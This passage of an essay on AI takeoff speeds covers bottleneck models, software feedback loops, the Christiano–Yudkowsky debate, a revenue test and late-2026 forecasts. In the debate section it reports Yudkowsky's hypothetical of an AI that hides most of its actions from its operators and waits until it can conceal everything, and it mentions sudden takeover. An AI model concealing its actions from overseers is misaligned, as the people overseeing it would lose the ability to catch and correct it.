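Here *d* is the delay and *T* is the time capability takes to double, with capability measured by something like the work an AI does per dollar. With a delay of two months, the leader is 12% more capable if capability doubles every year, four times as capable if it doubles every month, and about 400 times as capable if it doubles every week.

A delay that hardly matters today could therefore produce a local takeoff if progress became fast enough. AI could shorten some delays by adapting general models to new tasks. It would do less to shorten others, such as the time a hospital needs to approve new software. Matching gains make a local takeoff much less likely, provided they also arrive sooner as progress speeds up.

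### Breadth and bottlenecks

A very fast AI can still make slow progress if it has to wait for work that it can't speed up. A formula from computer engineering, called Amdahl's law, gives the overall effect:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

*f* is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does 90 days of that work 100 times faster. That part now takes 0.9 days, but the other 10 days remain, so the project takes 10.9 days and the speed-up is about 9.

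| Share of the work that AI speeds up (*f*) | Speed-up if that part is 100 times faster | Speed-up if that part is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 100 |

Broad gains raise *f*, the share of the work that AI speeds up, and narrow gains raise *s*, how many times faster AI makes that share. At first they can be equally valuable. If AI does half of the work twice as fast, the overall speed-up is about 1.3. Doing 90% of the work twice as fast raises it to about 1.8, and so does doing the original half ten times as fast. But once AI does half of the work 100 times as fast, further narrow gains add almost nothing, while extending that help to 90% of the work raises the overall speed-up from about 2 to about 9.

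This makes it hard for a system that is good only at coding to cause a fast takeoff. It would need to become good at most of AI research, including choosing experiments and judging results, though it could remain bad at law or cooking. Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of AI's effect on research so far. If staff really work 12 times faster and the company's progress has only doubled, the formula implies that AI speeds up about 55% of what determines the pace.

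The formula assumes that the amount of slow work stays the same, but a laboratory short of computer chips might use its extra programming time to design smaller experiments that answer the same questions. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why a large speed-up in one activity can have a small overall effect than for setting a permanent limit.

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, models the waiting in more detail in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). An agent has a list of ideas and tests them one at a time. With probability β it picks the best idea on the list, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share *q* of the ideas would work, the chance that its next test succeeds is:

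$$\beta + (1-\beta)\,q$$

If one idea in 100 would work, an ordinary agent with a β of 0.1 has a 10.9% chance of success and a very intelligent agent with a β of 0.9 has a 90.1% chance, so the intelligent agent progresses about eight times faster. If half of the ideas would work, it progresses only 1.7 times faster, because random choices are already quite good. It can never progress more than nine times faster, because nine is the ratio of the two values of β.

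In Luuk's simulations, each test takes the same time for the intelligent agent as for the ordinary one. Even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, but only 9.4 when each test took a hundredth as long, as on a computer. Compulsory approvals also reduced the intelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one on computer-based work from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

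Luuk's limit of nine follows from the assumption that intelligence only helps an agent choose between tests. A better scientist may also invent a quicker test or learn more from each result. But laboratory tests do take longer than computation, and Luuk accepts that purely digital work is much less constrained. AI research is mostly digital, so slow physical tests should delay AI's effects on medicine or manufacturing more than they delay the improvement of AI itself.

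### Does software progress feed on itself?

A software intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement through better software, without needing more chips. Whether the self-improvement speeds up or dies down depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency means how much useful work an AI company gets from the same chips.

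Suppose AI does all the research. Each time software efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If *r* is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much effort as the last one, and twice as many researchers are working on it, so it takes the same time. If *r* is 0.5, the next doubling needs four times as much effort, so it takes twice as long. In general:

$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = 2^{\,1/r - 1}$$

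The next table assumes that the first doubling takes one month. Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times more efficient.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 53 months |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 months |

*r* is related to the *k* in the growth equation for Yudkowsky's argument by *k* = 2 − 1/*r*, so an *r* above 1 has the same effect as a *k* above 1. The advantage of *r* is that researchers can try to estimate it by comparing how much effort went into a field such as computer vision with how much more efficient its programs became.

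In 2025, Tom Davidson, by then at the research organisation Forethought, estimated *r* at about 1.2, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. Progress slows down quickly at the low end of that range and explodes at the high end. Davidson and a colleague thought there was about a 60% chance that fully automated AI research would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into that time.

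The estimates come from a period when computing power and research staff grew together. With a fixed number of chips, twice as many AI researchers would have half as many chips each for experiments, so they might not do twice as much useful research. That would make a software explosion less likely than the past values of *r* suggest. Eventually, *r* should also fall as the software approaches the best the chips can support.

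An AI that was strong mainly at AI research could start a fast takeoff, because the feedback loop of AI improving AI can continue without gains in medicine or law.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's 2023 report models a takeoff that also involves money and chips. Its main quantity is effective compute, which is the physical computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A training run counts as ten times larger if the developer uses ten times as many chips or software that is ten times as efficient.

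In the model, companies spend on chips and research, which increases the effective compute of the largest training run. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of human tasks, including research on chips and software. That research makes effective compute grow faster, and the rising value of AI attracts more investment. Tasks that AI can't do yet are bottlenecks throughout.

The length of takeoff depends on how much more effective compute AI needs to do all cognitive tasks than to do 20% of them, and on how quickly developers can supply it. Davidson's best guess was that AI needs 10,000 times as much. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, closing that gap would take four years. If help from AI raised growth to a hundredfold a year after the first two years, it would take three years in total.

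Davidson's overall median forecast was that takeoff would last about three years. He gave it about a 25% chance of lasting less than a year, a 10% chance of less than three months and a 20% chance of more than a decade.

The gap of 10,000 is closely related to the dispute about general and narrow AI. If a system that could do a fifth of the tasks needed only twice as much training to do the rest, general AI would follow almost at once, leaving little time for partial systems to spread. A very large gap would leave years in which companies used AI for some tasks but not others. Barnett's hypothetical costs, which are huge for the general model and small afterwards, are an extreme case of a small gap.

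The model has two limitations for this purpose. It uses one quantity to predict all of an AI's abilities, but real AI systems can be excellent at mathematics and poor at choosing between research proposals. It also treats AI development as a single worldwide process, so it can estimate how long takeoff lasts but not whether one company gets ahead.

### Christiano's case that weaker AI comes first

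Paul Christiano expects the economy to change a great deal before the most powerful AI arrives. He calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over four years (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubles in a single year. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he pointed out that AI has a larger impact sooner in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

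He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse. The slightly worse AI would also transform the world, with nearly as much effect on growth and military power, so the most powerful AI would arrive in an economy that AI had already changed.

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this online in 2021. Yudkowsky accepted that every technology has precursors but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI techniques, yet it broke the trend in Go. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the same pile of uranium and graphite could almost do so, but it was still useless as a source of power.

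An AI's own strategy could create another threshold, where a small improvement in concealment leads to a huge change in behaviour. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators. It would have a reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting, because they might otherwise catch it.

Yudkowsky also doubted that weaker AI could transform the economy in time. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if trials and approvals take most of the time. AI might be able to drive cars years before governments allowed it to. He expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone.

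They also disagreed about chimpanzees. Christiano argued that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science or develop technology, so a small change could make their descendants much better at both. AI companies do select for usefulness, so they should pick up easy improvements as they go. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution before humans to a company that forgot to have a sales department. The company's sales could jump when it opened one, but few companies would make that mistake.

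Yudkowsky replied that human evolution still shows that a small design change can make a mind useful in many new areas. That seems right, but we can't infer from it how often AI developers will come across such a change, or how much money they will have made from weaker systems by then.

Christiano argued that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it. The evidence from Anthropic supports him, since AI noticeably sped up the company's research while people still made many of the important decisions. But if *r* is well above 1, self-improvement could still go from mediocre to very fast within months.

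The first step of Christiano's argument has held up well, since general AI became useful and attracted enormous investment long before it could do everything. The second step looks weaker, because AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis has not yet brought the world economy anywhere near 19% growth. Yudkowsky was right that effects can lag well behind capabilities.

### The revenue test

In 2023 Christiano proposed using AI companies' revenue to test the slow and fast takeoff views. If takeoff is slow, general AI should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. If takeoff is fast, it might earn much less by then, and Christiano guessed anywhere from $10 million, for a few people in a basement, to $10 trillion.

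He spread the probability of a fast takeoff evenly over the six tenfold steps from $10 million to $10 trillion. AI was earning about $1 billion a year in 2023, two steps up, so it had already passed through a third of the range without a fast takeoff. The odds should therefore shift towards a slow takeoff by a factor of 1/(1 − ⅓), or 1.5.

Anthropic's revenue has since grown to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Its run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $70 billion, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). The two run rates total about $151 billion, a little over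 0.1% of the world economy.

| Yearly revenue from general AI | Share of the fast-takeoff range already passed | Shift in the odds towards a slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (2023) | 33% | 1.5 times |
| $100 billion | 67% | 3 times |
| $151 billion (Anthropic and OpenAI, late 2026) | 70% | 3.3 times |
| $1 trillion | 83% | 6 times |

Someone who began with even odds would give a slow takeoff about a 77% chance on this evidence alone. The revenue total leaves out Google and many smaller companies, but adding them would hardly change the result, since doubling the revenue moves it only about a third of a step.

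Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff, rejected the test. He didn't think language models were an early form of AGI, so his belief in a fast takeoff implied nothing about how much they would earn. Similarly, he said, the law of conservation of energy can't be used to predict how quickly a radioactive material decays. Language translation alone was reportedly a $60 billion industry, and people had known for decades that computers could do some of it.

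Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must also expect weaker AI not to transform the world first, so some level of AI revenue must count as evidence against their view. This seems right, but Byrnes's objection makes the size of the shift very uncertain. Suppose someone who expects a fast takeoff had always expected AI revenue to reach between $100 billion and $10 trillion. Then revenue of $151 billion has ruled out only 9% of the possibilities and shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.1.

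The test could also start to favour a fast takeoff. Christiano's slow takeoff requires revenue of $10 trillion before superintelligence, 66 times the industry's $151 billion. Even if the whole industry grew twelvefold in the next year, as Anthropic did in the last one, its revenue would reach only about $1.8 trillion. If superintelligence arrived by then, it would come well before revenue reached $10 trillion.

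Growth that fast looks unlikely. Anthropic's revenue run rate jumped in October, but the company warned in its filing that growth may slow (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO* reports that revenue growth had already fallen in the third quarter, while METR found that the company's technical progress was speeding up. We would expect this combination if AI research were ahead and its benefits had not yet reached customers, but a shortage of computing power or price competition could also explain it.

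Christiano, the best-known advocate of slow takeoff, now thinks a very rapid change could be close. In the Patel podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. His main short-term worry, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), is that AI development "is increasingly automated". He therefore takes seriously a future in which AI research leads and the economy has little time to respond.

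### A new kind of AI

In 2025, Byrnes gave a fuller argument for a sudden leap. He expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI, more like the human brain, rather than from language models. People can work out how to do unfamiliar things, and they keep what they learn. Byrnes thinks the brain does this with a fairly simple learning method. The same basic brain design lets one person become a surgeon and another an engineer.

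On this view, the new AI would do nothing impressive until its developers had nearly finished it. Byrnes guessed that going from the first signs of something like AGI to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. Thirty person-years is three years of work for ten people, or three months for 120. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, estimated millions of person-years for a similar gap.

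Language models imitate human text, so they acquire useful human skills early in training. An AI that worked everything out for itself might spend a long time at a level nobody would pay for. Byrnes compares such an AI to AlphaZero, which needed a lot of training to match a skilled player and only a little more to become far better than any person.

If Byrnes is right, general AI would leap ahead of narrow AI. Specialised products built on language models would do little to help others keep up, because they would use a different and weaker technology. The takeoff would probably be fast, and it could be local if a small team kept its method secret.

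Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expects even a new kind of AI to arrive more gradually. An early version would probably be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much computing power as a human brain to match a top expert. Developers would run it on huge clusters of chips as soon as it was worth the cost, and could combine it with language models. He expects someone to automate large parts of AI research this way more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

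He also thinks the AlphaZero comparison supports a slower change than Byrnes suggests. By his estimate, going from a skilled Go player to a strongly superhuman one takes roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing power. If developers increased their effective compute tenfold each year, that would take 1.5 to 2.5 years. It could take much less time if they switched existing data centres from language models to the new method.

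Another reply is that evolution built the brain in small steps, and each step had to be useful, or at least harmless, when it appeared, so a partial version of the brain's method should be useful too. But AI researchers may not find the parts in the same order. Engineers invented the steam engine gradually, yet someone who copied a modern one piece by piece might not get it to work until they added the last piece.

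Greenblatt's point about inefficient early versions is the hardest for Byrnes to answer, because AI companies now have enormous computing resources and strong reasons to try anything promising. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic alone has about $900 billion in purchase and lease commitments, almost all for computing. A small team could still find the method first, but it would have to reach superintelligence before any larger company noticed and copied it.

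Events since 2023 have also weakened part of Byrnes's case. At the time, he expected language models to level off as assistants to skilled people, though he said he could easily be wrong. Models descended from them now make important mathematical discoveries and control robots. A better kind of AI may still be possible, but it would have to overtake much stronger rivals, and those rivals could also help other laboratories reproduce it.

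### Forecasts in November 2026

On 10 November the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to do all office work better than top experts.

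Three months earlier, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) focused mostly on automated coding, which Lifland and colleagues forecast partly from AI companies' revenue and partly from how much AI speeds up programmers. Their forecasts hardly changed in that update. The forecasts changed in November mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening so soon.

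They then estimated the arrival date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent pace of progress in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

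These methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. They rely heavily on data from Anthropic, much of which outsiders can't check, and three of them are simple extrapolations of a recent trend. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling could contain errors. The full model gave a later date when they required it to match how little AI seemed to be helping in May, so the forecast could change considerably if the acceleration started earlier or later.

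Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later, with a median of 2040. That is still a large change from 2025, when he told Patel that AGI was another three decades away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel interviewed him and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's forecast. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

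Erdil traced the difference mainly to the software intelligence explosion. For one to happen, better AI would have to keep making AI research more productive through many rounds of improvement, with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. The result might be something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought there was only a 10–20% chance of this happening in the next three years and that the evidence didn't justify a higher estimate. In terms of the models above, he doubted that *r* would stay above 1 for long while chips and data were fixed.

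Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a great deal. He expects the automated researchers to remove many of AI's remaining weaknesses, such as how much data it needs to learn a skill, so that AI can learn quickly from all sorts of experience. He therefore expects AI to automate AI research first and to gain much of its generality as a result.

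Most of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil isn't about whether general AI can outpace specialised systems, and neither of them presented it that way. Someone could agree with Kokotajlo about the speed of takeoff and still expect several companies to go through it together. Erdil's doubts about a software explosion don't depend on specialised products keeping up with general AI.

Erdil's and Kokotajlo's predictions for 2027 should be easy to tell apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects robots that can fold laundry at about human speed and AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop.
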